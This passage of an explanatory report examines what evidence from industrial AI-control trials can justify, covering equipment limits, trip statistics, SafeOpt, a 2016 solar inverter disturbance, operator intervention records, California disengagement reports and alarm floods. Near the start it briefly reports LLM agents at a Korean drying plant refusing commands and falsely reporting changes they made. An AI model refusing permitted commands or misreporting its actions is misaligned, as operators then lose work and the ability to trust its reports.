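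AI agents are also starting to prepare instructions for laboratory robots. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *Inside AutoLabs*, describes an agent at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States that turns a scientist's goal into steps for an automated workstation. The agent checks its own work but still needs an expert's supervision. The A-Lab's mistakes are a good reason to keep the expert, since a system can repeat an error when it checks its own work.

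The live runs at the Korean air-drying plant are still more informative about LLM agents that send commands to industrial equipment than the hotel controller, which is in shadow mode and can't yet provide comparable evidence of physical results. Joo and Kim counted refused commands and falsely reported changes, problems that a statement such as "basically, no human intervention" could hide.

### What outsiders can check

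The four main trials differ most in the evidence they offer to someone who wasn't there:

| Trial | What the result was compared with | Interventions reported | Measurements published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's data centres | Efficiency before AI control | No count | Chart of average efficiency |
| Luo and colleagues' buildings | A rule-based controller on alternate days | Reasons for leaving AI control, but no count | Charts of results |
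| Yokogawa's distillation column | Earlier steam use under manual control | "Basically" none, but no count | None |
| A-Lab in 2023 | No parallel experiments without the AI | Average hardware exception rate, not specific to the trial | Diffraction patterns for reported successes |

Only Luo and colleagues' trials had a control condition that ran alongside the AI. A similar design could work for the distillation column if operators could safely return to manual control every few days, although each switch might disturb the process. It would be harder in the A-Lab, because a recipe that worked one day would already be known the next. The laboratory could instead divide its targets at random between the AI and human chemists.

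Luo and colleagues could easily have published a count of interventions, but they did not. In their trials, the AI was in charge for about 45 days at each site and made 288 decisions a day, or about 13,000 per site. The savings would be easier to interpret if readers knew how often the AI lost control, why, and whether this happened mainly in hot weather, when savings were hardest to achieve.

The A-Lab's errors are the most thoroughly documented of the four systems, partly because its team published measurements that critics could re-analyse. Google, Yokogawa, and Luo and colleagues published no raw readings, so outsiders can't check their results in the same way. The lack of similar criticism is not evidence that those three systems made fewer mistakes.

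## When does trial evidence justify changing an equipment limit?

A plant that runs its own trial can examine every reading, which outsiders usually can't, but it still has to decide what the readings justify. For example, a month without a trip is weak evidence for the proposal to raise the invented tank's highest permitted set point from 80 to 82 °C. A month is short compared with the time between rare faults, and the tank spent that month at or below 80 °C.

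### Five limits, one inside another

The tank's operating limit is one of five limits. The preferred range and design limit below are new, and all the figures are invented.

| Limit | Invented tank | What it depends on | What operating records can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred range | 75 to 79 °C | Steam use and product quality | Most of the evidence |
| Operating limit | Set point of 80 °C | Room needed below the alarm | How far the temperature overshoots, and how fast faults develop |
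| Alarm limit | 85 °C | Time an operator needs before the trip | How quickly operators have responded |
| Trip | 90 °C | What could go wrong above it | Sensor errors, false trips, and how fast the steam shuts off |
| Design limit | 120 °C | Strength of the vessel at its working pressure | Hours spent at each temperature, to compare with inspections |

Records are most useful for the inner limits because the plant operates there nearly all the time. For example, raising the alarm from 85 to 86 °C would leave an operator four minutes before the trip instead of five, and the alarm log shows how often four minutes would have been enough.

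Changing the trip limit or the design limit requires engineering analysis. The trip is meant to keep the tank below 90 °C, so if it works, the records contain almost nothing about higher temperatures. Engineers have to work out whether the liquid could boil, react or burst a pipe at those temperatures. The design limit depends on the vessel's materials, wall thickness and pressure. Even a large number of good batches at 80 °C doesn't show that the steel is safe at 125 °C.

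Even a small change to an inner limit can affect how long materials last. Suppose the tank's plastic lining lasts ten years at 80 °C but only five at 82 °C. A 35-day trial at 82 °C would use up about 2% of the lining's life, but the temperature chart would look excellent and an inspector would probably see no damage.

The American Petroleum Institute's *Integrity Operating Windows* (RP 584, 2021) is a guide to setting limits of this kind in the oil industry. An integrity operating window is a set of limits on process variables, such as temperature or pressure, that can affect the equipment's condition if they stay outside the limits for a certain time. The limits are meant to prevent unexpected damage that could cause a leak. Engineers decide which variables need limits by first identifying the ways the equipment could deteriorate, as Chemical Engineering's *Implementing Integrity Operating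 Window Program* explains.

RP 584 divides the limits into three classes. Inspectioneering's *Integration of Integrity Operating Windows into Process Safety Management* (2020) gives the typical time that damage takes in the first two:

- **Critical limits.** Exceeding one causes rapid deterioration, typically within hours to days.
- **Standard limits.** Exceeding one for a specified period increases damage over weeks to months, or before the next major maintenance shutdown.
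- **Informational limits.** These help engineers follow long-term damage.

A 35-day trial is long enough to reveal most damage in the first class, some in the second and almost none in the third, which would include damage to the tank's lining. Staying inside a window doesn't guarantee that damage will be slight. Inspectioneering says only that the damage should be predictable.

An integrity window can also go out of date. API's *Integrity Operating Windows* (2014), the previous edition, already had a chapter on updating the limits. But *Managing an IOW Implementation Program from Development to Sustainment* (Inspectioneering, 2024) reports that sites often define their windows without setting up a full programme to manage them, or let the programme lapse. This matters more as equipment ages, and AIChE, the American chemical engineers' institute, says most refineries are running well beyond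 their design lives.

### How little a quiet month proves

Suppose the tank runs for 840 hours without a trip, as long as Yokogawa's 35-day trial. If trips happen independently and at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is:

P(no trips) = e^(−λ*T*)

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a quiet trial, an engineer sets this chance to 5% and solves for λ. The answer is very close to 3 ÷ *T*, a shortcut that statisticians call the rule of three. For the tank, it gives:

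3 ÷ 840 = 0.0036 trips an hour, or one every 280 hours

This is the 95% upper bound. The true rate may be far lower, but the trial does not rule out a trip every 12 days, or about 31 a year. To support a claim of no more than one trip a year, the tank would have to run for three years without one. A claim of no more than one trip in ten years would require 30 years without a trip, or one year without a trip on each of 30 identical tanks with no shared causes of failure.

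The hours also have to be relevant. If the AI chose its highest set point for only 84 of the 840 hours, the trial provides much less evidence about running at that set point, and the upper bound for those conditions is one trip every 28 hours.

Less serious events can provide more information because they are more common. Suppose the 840-hour trial had ten alarms, and four of the previous 200 alarms ended in a trip. Ten alarms would then lead to 0.2 trips on average, so the estimated rate is one trip every 4,200 hours. This uses the records better than counting only trips, but it assumes that alarms under the AI are as easy to deal with as earlier ones. The estimate is also not an upper bound, and the true rate could be higher because the calculation uses only ten alarms and four trips.

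### Why 59 batches?

Counting trips leaves out how close each batch came to tripping. The plant could instead record the highest temperature in each batch and estimate how often future batches will exceed the highest value so far.

Suppose the tank has run *n* comparable batches, and let the 95% level be the temperature that 95% of all such batches stay below. Each batch has a 95% chance of staying below this level, so the chance that all *n* do is 0.95ⁿ, which is 5.1% for 58 batches and 4.8% for 59. After 59 batches, the plant can therefore be 95% confident that the highest temperature observed is at or above the 95% level, and so that at least 95% of future batches will stay below that temperature.

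The calculation works even if peak temperatures don't follow a bell curve, which they rarely do. At two batches a day, 59 batches take about a month. If the hottest batch reached 82.4 °C, the plant has good evidence that no more than one batch in 20 will exceed that temperature.

One batch in 20 is still three a month, and the calculation doesn't show how hot those three could get. To have the same confidence about 99% of batches, a plant needs to run 299 batches, which takes five months. For 99.9%, it needs 2,995, which takes more than four years.

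### When the past stops being comparable

Both calculations assume that future conditions will resemble those in the trial. A tank loses more heat in winter, so a winter trial may not show how the AI behaves in July. Valves wear, suppliers change ingredients, and the boiler may serve more tanks next year. As conditions change, the quiet hours already recorded become less relevant, even though the total keeps growing.

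Changes to the AI are easier to miss. If the tank's AI retrained every night, like the hotel controller, 59 batches at two a day would come from about 30 versions, each of which ran at most two batches. The plant could still treat the trial as a test of the whole retraining process, but it would need to assume that tonight's version is no worse than a typical earlier one.

Choosing the period after seeing the results also invalidates the calculation. If the true rate is one trip every 280 hours, a given 840-hour period has a 5% chance of having no trips. If a company runs 20 such tanks, there is a 64% chance that at least one has no trips during its trial, and a report about that tank alone would look convincing. The plant should set the trial's start, length and conditions in advance and report every trip.

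*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of handling old data when equipment changes. Engineers can build the expected change into the statistical model, so that old results count for less, or they can discard old data, either after detecting a change or once the data reaches a certain age. The first method works better when engineers know how the equipment drifts. For the tank, it would be simpler to start a new count after a valve replacement or a new AI version, and keep the earlier data for comparison.

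The plant's proposed change to 82 °C is the biggest change in conditions. All 59 batches ran with a set point of 80 °C or lower, so applying their results to 82 °C requires an assumption about what happens between those temperatures.

### SafeOpt

The SafeOpt algorithm makes this assumption explicit. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) designed it to search for better settings while testing only those it has classified as safe (*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*). They tried it on film recommendations and on electrical stimulation of the spinal cord for injured patients, where a bad setting could cause pain.

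The algorithm starts from at least one setting known to be safe. It allows a new setting *x*′ if some setting *x* that it has already judged safe satisfies:

*l*(*x*) − *L* × |*x* − *x*′| ≥ *h*

For the tank, *x* is the set point, and the safety measure is the margin between the highest temperature in a batch and the 85 °C alarm. The other terms are:

- ***l*(*x*)**, the lower confidence bound on the margin at *x*. The records suggest that the true margin is very unlikely to be smaller than this.
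- ***L***, the most that the margin could change for each degree of change in the set point.
- ***h***, the smallest margin the plant will accept.

Suppose the margin at 80 °C has a lower bound of 3.0 °C, *L* is 1.2, and *h* is 0.5 °C. The plant can then check each proposed set point:

| Proposed set point | Worst-case margin | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| 81 °C | 3.0 − 1.2 × 1 = 1.8 °C | Yes |
| 82 °C | 3.0 − 1.2 × 2 = 0.6 °C | Yes |
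| 83 °C | 3.0 − 1.2 × 3 = −0.6 °C | No |

The plant may test 82 °C but not yet 83 °C. If batches at 82 °C give a lower bound of 1.8 °C on the margin, the worst-case margin at 83 °C is 1.8 − 1.2 = 0.6 °C, and the plant may test 83 °C too. If they give a lower bound of only 0.6 °C, the next increase can be at most about 0.1 °C, so the search is effectively over.

Between steps, SafeOpt uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the safety measure at every setting and the uncertainty of each estimate. It then tests the setting with the most uncertain estimate among the safe settings that might be the best or whose results might show that more settings are safe. The 2015 version uses one measure for both performance and safety. The tank would need a later version that keeps them separate, because maximizing the safety margin would just select the coldest set point.

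Sui and colleagues prove that, if the assumptions hold, the algorithm has a high probability of never testing an unsafe setting. It also gets close to the best setting it can reach safely. A better setting may lie beyond a range of unsafe ones, but a safe method cannot reach it.

Passing this test isn't enough to justify a new limit for the tank. The margin comes from ordinary batches, in which the valve works. If the valve stuck open with the tank at 82 °C, the alarm would sound in three minutes instead of five, however large the margin had been in ordinary batches. The rule also doesn't account for the lining. It only indicates whether the next test is likely to set off an alarm in normal operation.

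### Where the guarantee breaks

The proof holds only if *l*(*x*) is a true lower bound. Bounds that satisfy the theory are often so cautious that the algorithm can't explore, so programmers usually substitute a convenient one, such as two standard deviations below the estimate. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues tested this shortcut in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), using a simulation that otherwise suited the method. SafeOpt broke the safety limit in 2,862 of 10,000 runs. The rate would differ on real equipment, but a shortcut that fails in 29% of runs under favourable conditions can't support a safety guarantee.

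The value of *L* is just as important. If the tank's margin could fall by 1.6 °C per degree, the worst case at 82 °C would be 3.0 − 3.2 = −0.2 °C, and a batch could set off the alarm. Fiedler and colleagues point out that *L* can't be measured safely in the trial, because measuring how fast the margin changes means testing new settings, and those tests already have to be safe. For the tank, an engineer would have to take *L* from physics or a simulator and round it up.

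They propose a version whose safety depends only on *L* and a bound on the measurement noise. This version is more practical for a plant because engineers can discuss *L* in familiar terms, as degrees of margin per degree of set point. The original also needs a bound on an abstract measure of the unknown function's complexity, which few engineers could estimate.

### Trials on two particle accelerators

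Experience on real equipment is mixed. Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2022) used methods related to SafeOpt on two accelerators at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland (*Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization*). On the proton accelerator, the software adjusted focusing magnets to reduce the number of particles lost from the beam. Lost particles can damage the machine, so an interlock stops the beam if any monitored signal goes too high. The software had to keep 224 of these signals below their limits.

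Where a signal had a warning limit below its interlock limit, the researchers gave the software the warning limit, so a small mistake would break the software's rule without stopping the beam. The plant could do the same by keeping test batches below the tank's alarm limit, not just its trip limit.

Kirschner and colleagues ran their first tests with a weak beam and five magnets. A standard search method with no safety rule stopped the beam at its 12th step, and a version of their own method without the safety rule stopped it at its 19th. Another standard method crossed a warning limit but didn't stop the beam. The researchers report no violations by the safe versions.

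At full beam strength, with 16 magnets, one of the safe versions did stop the beam. It adjusted one magnet at a time, and its run ended after 110 steps. The researchers had set no safety margin and had combined all 224 signals into one by taking the highest. They think the combined signal made the software's confidence bounds wrong, or noise pushed a signal over a limit it was already near. The bounds describe the average signal at a setting, so a single noisy reading can exceed the limit even when the average doesn't. This is why *h* in the tank example is 0.5 °C and not zero.

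A different safe version, which searched in the most promising direction, completed the full-strength test twice without stopping the beam. This is encouraging, but by the same calculation used for quiet trials, two clean runs are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 78% per run.

The failure records also don't show how far the signals exceeded their limits, which would be the most useful number, because the protection system stopped the beam before the software had registered the measurement. To learn from trips, a plant needs a recorder that keeps sampling through them.

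Limiting each change to 10% of a magnet's range also saved time. Without this limit, the search took about 1.5 times as long because the accelerator needed longer to settle after each large step. Small steps are also sensible because, as *Bayesian Optimization Algorithms for Accelerator Physics* (2023) notes, most violations happen at the beginning of a search, when the software has few observations from which to predict the limits.

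There is less evidence from other equipment than the number of publications suggests. Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 studies that used this family of methods to tune real hardware, and most used the simplest form, which has no safety constraints. Twenty-six were laboratory demonstrations on devices such as pendulums and small drones. In at least one study of a version designed to be safe, wrong settings in the statistical model led to safety violations.

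### Should one event be enough to tighten a limit?

Many engineers would lower a limit after one bad event but demand months of evidence before raising it. The usual justification is that a limit set too high does more harm than one set too low. Setting the tank's limit too low makes some batches take longer, while setting it too high overheats batches and, in a more dangerous plant, injures people.

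Suppose one of 59 batches overheated. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 2,300 to one in 11. Lowering the temperature limit would cost $50 a batch in lost time, and an overheated batch costs $10,000, so the lower limit pays for itself if it prevents more than one overheated batch in every 200 batches. That rate is well inside the plausible range, so the data don't show whether the lower limit would save money. Lowering it while engineers look for the cause is still a reasonable precaution, because lost production is easier to make up for than an injury.

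*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) describes an automatic rule with the same imbalance. The software keeps a caution score and updates it after each test:

new score = old score + η × (violation − α)

Here "violation" is 1 if the test broke the limit and 0 if it didn't, α is the accepted violation rate, and η controls the size of the changes. A higher score makes the software treat fewer settings as safe. If α is 5% and η is 1, one violation adds 0.95 to the score and each clean test subtracts 0.05, so 19 clean tests cancel one violation.

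Nineteen tests are too few for the tank. One violation in 20 tests matches the accepted 5%, but the true rate could still be as high as 22%. The rule keeps the long-run average violation rate near a target but allows violations along the way. That may be tolerable for a warning limit, but a plant shouldn't use the rule to decide how often a tank may trip.

Plants have good reasons not to tighten a limit after every event. Tightening may not address the cause. In the invented trace, the valve stuck, and a lower set point would have provided a few extra minutes without making the valve more reliable. One event may also be chance, and a plant that reacts to every chance event will keep changing its limits without improving anything. If it never reverses those changes, its limits will tighten year by year until the AI has no useful choices left. Luo and colleagues' trials showed that an AI can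 run out of useful choices when limits conflict.

A tighter limit can even be more dangerous. Lowering the tank's alarm from 85 to 81 °C would give operators more time to respond, but it would also cause alarms during ordinary batches, and people learn to ignore those. Lowering the trip would cause more shutdowns, each followed by a restart, and the Texas City explosion happened during a restart. Tightening the AI's operating limit is usually safer, but the plant has to check whether that is also true of an alarm or trip.

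It is therefore worth keeping the AI's operating limit easier to lower than to raise, as long as each reduction has a review date. After one serious event, the plant lowers the limit at once. If engineers find and repair the cause, they can restore the old limit without waiting for 59 clean batches, since the earlier evidence for it still applies. To go beyond the old limit, the plant needs enough comparable batches, a step small enough to pass the SafeOpt rule, an engineer's judgement on materials and faults, and formal approval.

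### How fault records changed a trip setting

By contrast, in a well-documented power grid case that didn't involve AI, engineers loosened a trip setting after a single day of faults. On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut fire in southern California reached a group of major power lines and caused 15 short circuits, four of which led to a loss of solar power. NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) describes the largest loss, at 11:45 a.m., when solar plants stopped supplying 1,178 megawatts. The plants' own equipment had stopped in response to the fault, which hadn't cut any of them off from the grid.

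The equipment involved was the inverters, which convert a solar panel's direct current into the grid's alternating current. American grids run at 60 cycles a second, or 60 Hz, and an inverter estimates this frequency from the shape of the voltage wave. The short circuit lasted about 42 milliseconds and made the wave jump. Because of the jump, some inverters estimated the frequency at below 57 Hz, and they were set to trip within 10 milliseconds at that reading. These trips accounted for about 700 of the lost megawatts.

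Three kinds of record let investigators work this out:

1. The power company's control system had sampled the plants' output about every four seconds. This showed the size of the loss, although a shorter dip could have gone unrecorded.
2. A separate network of frequency recorders showed that the grid had never fallen below 59.867 Hz, so the inverters' readings were false.
3. Fault recorders at substations had captured the voltage wave itself. The manufacturers played these recordings back into their inverters, and one model again calculated a frequency far below the true one, close to its 57 Hz trip setting.

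The replay was the decisive evidence because it reproduced the mistake. The inverter manufacturer and the grid operator agreed to make the inverters wait five seconds before tripping on low frequency and two seconds before tripping on high frequency, both much longer than the disturbance in the wave. They also agreed to shorten the restart delay after a trip from about five minutes to 150 seconds.

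A cause that engineers can reproduce is better evidence for changing a limit than a long run without trouble. Here, reproducing the cause showed that the quick trip had been protecting the inverters from a low frequency that didn't exist. The change looks hasty by the standard for raising the tank's limit, but counting days without trouble would have been a poor test because nobody had recognised the problem before the fire. Once the power company and grid operator knew what to look for, they found more losses, and NERC lists 11 between August 2016 and May 2017.

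The investigators also needed engineering analysis, since the fire showed only what had happened on one day. A separate loss of about 450 megawatts had occurred because many inverters pause when the voltage falls below 90% of normal. Simulations suggested that a worse fault could make about 7,200 megawatts pause at once. NERC recommended that inverters that pause return to their earlier output within five seconds. Preventing the pause would be harder, as at least one manufacturer said that 40% of its installed inverters would need major modification or replacement.

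A misread rule had contributed to the quick trips. NERC's standard PRC-024-2 defined a range of frequencies in which generators must not trip. Its table for the western grid listed "instantaneous trip" at 57 Hz and below, and many manufacturers thought this required their inverters to trip there, when it only allowed them to. The report recommended making this clear, and the next version, PRC-024-3, states that the area outside the no-trip zone is not a must-trip zone. NERC later wrote a separate standard, PRC-029-1, on how inverter-based plants must stay connected through disturbances.

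ESIG's *The Bluecut Fire and the Inadvertent Loss of 1200 MW*, a post from an association of grid engineers, notes that NERC also sent the industry an alert about inverter settings. Large losses continued. NERC's *900 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2018) covers another fire, in October 2017, and WECC's *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection* lists four disturbances in 2024, one of which cut solar and wind output by 1,046 megawatts. These totals don't show that the new frequency delays failed, because inverters can stop for several reasons, as they did in 2016. To judge the delays, engineers need to know why each inverter tripped in each later event and have a record of the settings it was using.

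## How should procedures and human responses change after a trial?

Engineers need to know why an operator took over from an AI, just as they need to know why an inverter tripped. The reason helps them decide whether to repair the equipment, retrain the AI or rewrite the operators' instructions.

### Five kinds of intervention

An intervention record already includes the operator's reason, the AI's proposal and a link to the outcome. After a trial, a reviewer can compare these and put each case in one of five classes. For the invented tank, they might look like this:

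| Class | Example | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Needed | The valve stuck open, and the operator closed the hand valve before the trip | Repair the valve |
| Precautionary | The operator shut off the steam at 84 °C, but the AI had already closed the control valve | Show the valve's position on the operator's screen |
| Mistaken | The operator opened the steam because one thermometer read 10 °C too low, although the other was correct | Tell operators to compare both thermometers first |
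| Late | The operator closed the hand valve six minutes after the alarm, when the tank had already tripped | Change the alarm, the staffing or the procedure |
| Missing | The alarm sounded and nobody acted | Find out whether anyone heard it |

Whether an intervention was precautionary or mistaken depends on what the operator could have known at the time. If her screen showed the temperature but not the valve's position, shutting off the steam at 84 °C was sensible. Calling it a mistake because of what an engineer found later would teach operators to delay intervening.

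Some interventions are hard to classify because nobody can observe what would have happened without them. If the operator shuts off the steam at 84 °C and the temperature peaks at 84.3 °C, the engineer has to estimate whether the AI would have kept the tank below the 85 °C alarm. The intervention was probably precautionary if the control valve was fully closed, because the tank was already losing heat, but it was needed if the valve was stuck at 60%.

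A low count of interventions is just as ambiguous. Suppose operators intervened twice in a month on each of two tanks, but the readings show that the procedure required action twice on the first tank and 20 times on the second. The first tank needed little intervention, while operators missed 18 problems on the second. To find missing interventions, the software has to search the readings for conditions that required action. The plant should write down those conditions before the trial, because it is easy to decide afterwards that an ignored event didn't matter.

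### California's disengagement reports

California's rules for self-driving cars show how much a count depends on its definition. *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, required companies testing these cars to keep data on each "disengagement", defined as the car leaving autonomous mode because its technology had failed or because safety required the test driver to take over immediately.

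Companies had to judge for themselves when safety required a driver to take over. Google's first report, for September 2014 to November 2015, listed 341 disengagements, but the company said its cars left autonomous mode many thousands of times a year, mostly for routine reasons. In 69 of the 341 cases, the driver had taken over for safety. Google replayed those 69 in a simulator and concluded that 13 would have ended in contact with another object without the takeover. The count for the same cars could therefore have been thousands, 341, 69 or 13, depending on the definition of a disengagement.

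Even the regulator, California's Department of Motor Vehicles, later described the rule more broadly than its wording. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* says that companies had to report "any deactivation of autonomous mode", including routine and precautionary ones. A company that read the rule this way would have looked much worse than one that followed the wording, even if their cars were equally good.

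The counts also created a bad incentive. A company could lower its count by testing on easier roads or by telling drivers to wait longer before taking over, and waiting longer makes testing more dangerous.

California updated its rules on 28 April 2026, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Companies now report a takeover only if the test driver was responding to a malfunction or degradation that prevented the system from driving reliably. In California DMV's *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template*, they give the date, time and place, and describe the causes using nine categories, such as software, hardware, weather and other road users. For privately owned cars, manufacturers don't have to give the time or place.

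The California DMV says that the old reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" and that commenters wanted to avoid reporting routine events. The new count should include fewer routine events, but nobody can compare it with the old numbers, and it still depends on the company's judgement. If a driver takes over in heavy rain, the company has to decide whether the rain had degraded the system or the driver was just being careful. Outsiders can't check that decision because the form has no field for what the car was about to do.

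A plant's recorder captures routine interventions automatically, so the plant has less reason to leave them out. It can keep them all and publish the count for each class, along with the hours of operation and the number of occasions that required action.

### How long does a response take?

Classifying an intervention as late requires a deadline and a measured response time. A response has four stages, and the records can give a time for each. The following figures, for 100 alarms on the invented tank, are also invented:

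| Stage | From | To | Median (minutes) | 95th percentile (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Alarm sounds | Operator acknowledges it | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Diagnose | Acknowledgement | Operator decides what to do | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| Act | Decision | Hand valve closed | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| See an effect | Hand valve closed | Temperature stops rising | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Whole response | Alarm sounds | Temperature stops rising | 2.4 | 6.0 |

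The 95th percentile is the time within which 95% of responses finished. The four stages' 95th percentiles add up to 6.5 minutes, more than the 6.0 minutes for the whole response, because an operator who is slow at one stage usually isn't slow at all of them.

The boundary between diagnosing and acting is the hardest to find. In the earlier trace, the operator acknowledged the alarm after 30 seconds and closed the hand valve 90 seconds later, but the log doesn't show when she decided to close it. A radio call or a change of screen may show roughly when she did. The acknowledgement may not show when she read the alarm either, since people sometimes silence an alarm before reading it.

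With a stuck valve, the tank trips five minutes after the alarm. The median response time of 2.4 minutes is well within that limit, but at least one response in 20 takes six minutes or more and would come too late. The plant could observe these slow responses because the temperature rose more slowly in most of the 100 alarms, so the tank didn't trip before the response. If the tank does trip first, the reviewer should count the response as longer than the time available instead of leaving it out.

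A year with only 20 alarms would provide too few responses for this measurement. The chance that the slowest of 20 responses reaches the true 95th percentile is 64%. Raising that chance to 95% takes 59 responses, the same number as for the peak temperatures of batches.

### An earlier alarm

Moving the alarm from 85 to 83 °C would give the operator seven minutes before the trip, one more than the 95th percentile. This follows a principle in *Why is alarm management an issue?*, by the British safety regulator HSE, that operators should have enough time to carry out their response before the situation gets worse. But HSE also expects every alarm to be useful and relevant, and an alarm at 83 °C will sometimes sound during an ordinary batch.

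The records can show how often a proposed alarm would have sounded. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from a chemical engineers' institution, suggests checking how a proposed change would have affected the past month's or year's alarms. In the earlier example of 59 batches, the hottest reached 82.4 °C, so an alarm at 83 °C would not have sounded in any of them. The true rate of nuisance alarms could still be as high as one batch in 20, or about three a month.

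Three more alarms a month add 36 a year to the tank's existing 20. If almost two alarms in three need no action, operators may start responding more slowly. The six-minute response time was measured with the old alarm, so the plant has to measure it again after the change.

The earlier alarm also conflicts with the proposal to raise the highest set point to 82 °C. With *L* at 1.2, the value used in the SafeOpt example, peak temperatures could rise by up to 2.4 °C, so a batch that used to peak at 81 °C could reach 83.4 °C and set off the alarm. The plant would probably have to choose between the higher set point and the earlier alarm.

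A better alarm for this fault would use the missed valve movements in the trace. If it required two misses in a row, it would have sounded at 10:00:26, 9 minutes and 34 seconds before the tank could trip. It would rarely sound in a normal batch, and it would direct the operator to the valve. It wouldn't detect a steam leak or a frozen thermometer, so the tank still needs the temperature alarm.

### Should the response be automatic?

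The plant could also have a separate system close a second steam valve at 85 °C, without relying on the operator. This would take seconds. HSE's *Control systems* gives one failure in ten as typical for an operator who has to take the correct action on demand. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, one in 100 may be possible.

Suppose each of the tank's 20 alarms a year would end in a trip unless the operator acted. If the operator failed to act on one alarm in ten, the trip would have to work twice a year, compared with once every five years if the operator failed on one in 100. The higher rate would rule out treating the trip as "low demand", a category HSE limits to safety systems that have to act no more than once a year.

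The main argument against an automatic response is that it can't distinguish a dangerous temperature rise from a harmless one. An operator might see that the temperature has almost peaked and let the batch continue, whereas the automatic system would stop it and force a restart. The automatic system also needs its own valve and thermometer because, like the trip, it has to be independent of the ordinary controls.

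If overheating the tank would only spoil a batch, the valve-position alarm and the existing trip are probably enough. If it could injure someone, the automatic response is easier to justify. According to HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, a plant that relies on an alarm and an operator to reduce a risk by more than a factor of ten has to treat them as a safety instrumented system. HSE's guidance on control systems also says such an alarm should be independent of the process controls, unless those controls meet the safety standard too. An alarm running inside the AI's own software would therefore be a poor choice.

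### Reviewing all the alarms together

An operator may be watching a hundred alarms besides the tank's. ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016), a US standard known as ISA-18.2, covers the whole set. So does *Alarm Systems* (2024), known as EEMUA 191, a guide from the British equipment users' association EEMUA.

Both treat alarm management as a continuing cycle. The plant first writes down what deserves an alarm and how to set priorities. In a step called rationalisation, a team that includes operators then reviews each alarm, decides whether to keep it, and records the reason. The plant monitors the results and uses them to choose what to review next. If a few alarms cause most of the trouble, the IChemE Safety Centre suggests fixing those first, because reviewing every alarm takes a lot of work.

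IChemE Safety Centre combines the benchmarks from ISA-18.2, its international counterpart IEC 62682, and the previous edition of EEMUA 191:

| Measure for one operator's console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Less than 1% | More than 2.5% |
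| Alarms left on for a long time, such as 24 hours | Fewer than 5 (10 in EEMUA 191) | More than 20 |
| Priorities | About 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high | – |

An alarm flood starts when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. The first target assumes that an operator takes about ten minutes to assess an alarm, act, and see the process recover. The benchmarks are for large plants with a central control room, and the IChemE Safety Centre advises smaller plants to adjust them.

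A target average of one alarm every ten minutes allows 52,560 alarms a year, so the tank's 36 nuisance alarms would hardly change the average. The average doesn't measure whether operators still trust the tank's alarm. It can also hide alarm floods, since a console with 144 alarms in a day meets the target even if 100 of them arrive within ten minutes.

The best-known example of an alarm flood occurred at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven on 24 July 1994. After a lightning storm disrupted the plant, an explosion and fires injured 26 people. HSE says that staff had faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before the explosion. In the last 11 minutes, two operators received 275 alarms, or about 125 each per ten minutes, which is more than 12 times the current target.

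HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists other failings. A control valve was shut while the control system indicated that it was open, the reverse of the false indication at Three Mile Island. Staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. Removing alarms would have helped them find the closed valve, but they also needed a rule for when to stop looking and shut the unit down.

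A plant run by an AI could have a low average alarm rate and still have alarm floods. The AI may prevent many of the small deviations that used to set off alarms, so the remaining alarms come mostly when the AI or the equipment has failed. Staff should therefore check the peak alarm rate and the time spent in flood before counting a quieter control room as an improvement.

### How airlines learn from ordinary flights

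Alarm reviews start from events serious enough to set off an alarm. Airlines also search the records of ordinary flights for smaller problems, a practice called flight data monitoring. International rules have required it for airlines' larger aeroplanes since 2005. It is voluntary but common in the United States.

The process has five steps:

1. A recorder on the aircraft stores measurements such as speed, height and control positions throughout every flight.
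2. Software compares each flight with set limits and marks deviations, such as an approach that is too fast or too steep.
3. An analyst checks whether each deviation was real or came from a faulty sensor.
4. A small group reviews the deviations without the pilots' names. If it needs to know why something happened, one trusted person, often from the pilots' union, contacts the crew in confidence.
5. The airline changes its procedures or training, then checks whether the deviation becomes less common.

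For the invented tank, the software might detect that operators often reopen the hand valve too quickly after cleaning, which makes the temperature overshoot by 2 °C. The plant could then correct the procedure, even though no alarm would have sounded.

Routine records can reveal skipped checks, as the investigation of a 2014 crash showed. A private jet ran off the runway at Bedford, Massachusetts, and all seven people on board died. The crew had not released the lock that holds the control surfaces still while the aircraft is parked. A full check of the controls before take-off would have revealed this. US investigators examined the jet's recorder and found that the crew had skipped the full check before 98% of the previous 175 take-offs. An industry association then examined almost 144,000 business flights and found that about 18% had taken off without a full check.

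It is harder to show that monitoring reduces accidents. Accidents are so rare that few airlines could measure a change, and airlines adopted monitoring in the same decades as better warning systems and training. Most of the direct evidence is about deviations, which are much more common.

Deviations can fall after a procedure is revised even if the revision didn't help. Suppose an airline finds 40 unstable approaches in 1,000 landings on its worst runway, revises the procedure, then finds 20 in the next 1,000. Chance alone would rarely halve the number on a runway picked in advance, but the airline picked this one because its number was high. Part of that high number was probably bad luck, so some of the improvement would have come without the new procedure. Comparing the runway with similar ones that kept the old procedure would give a fairer estimate of the revision's effect.

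### Should managers use the records to discipline staff?

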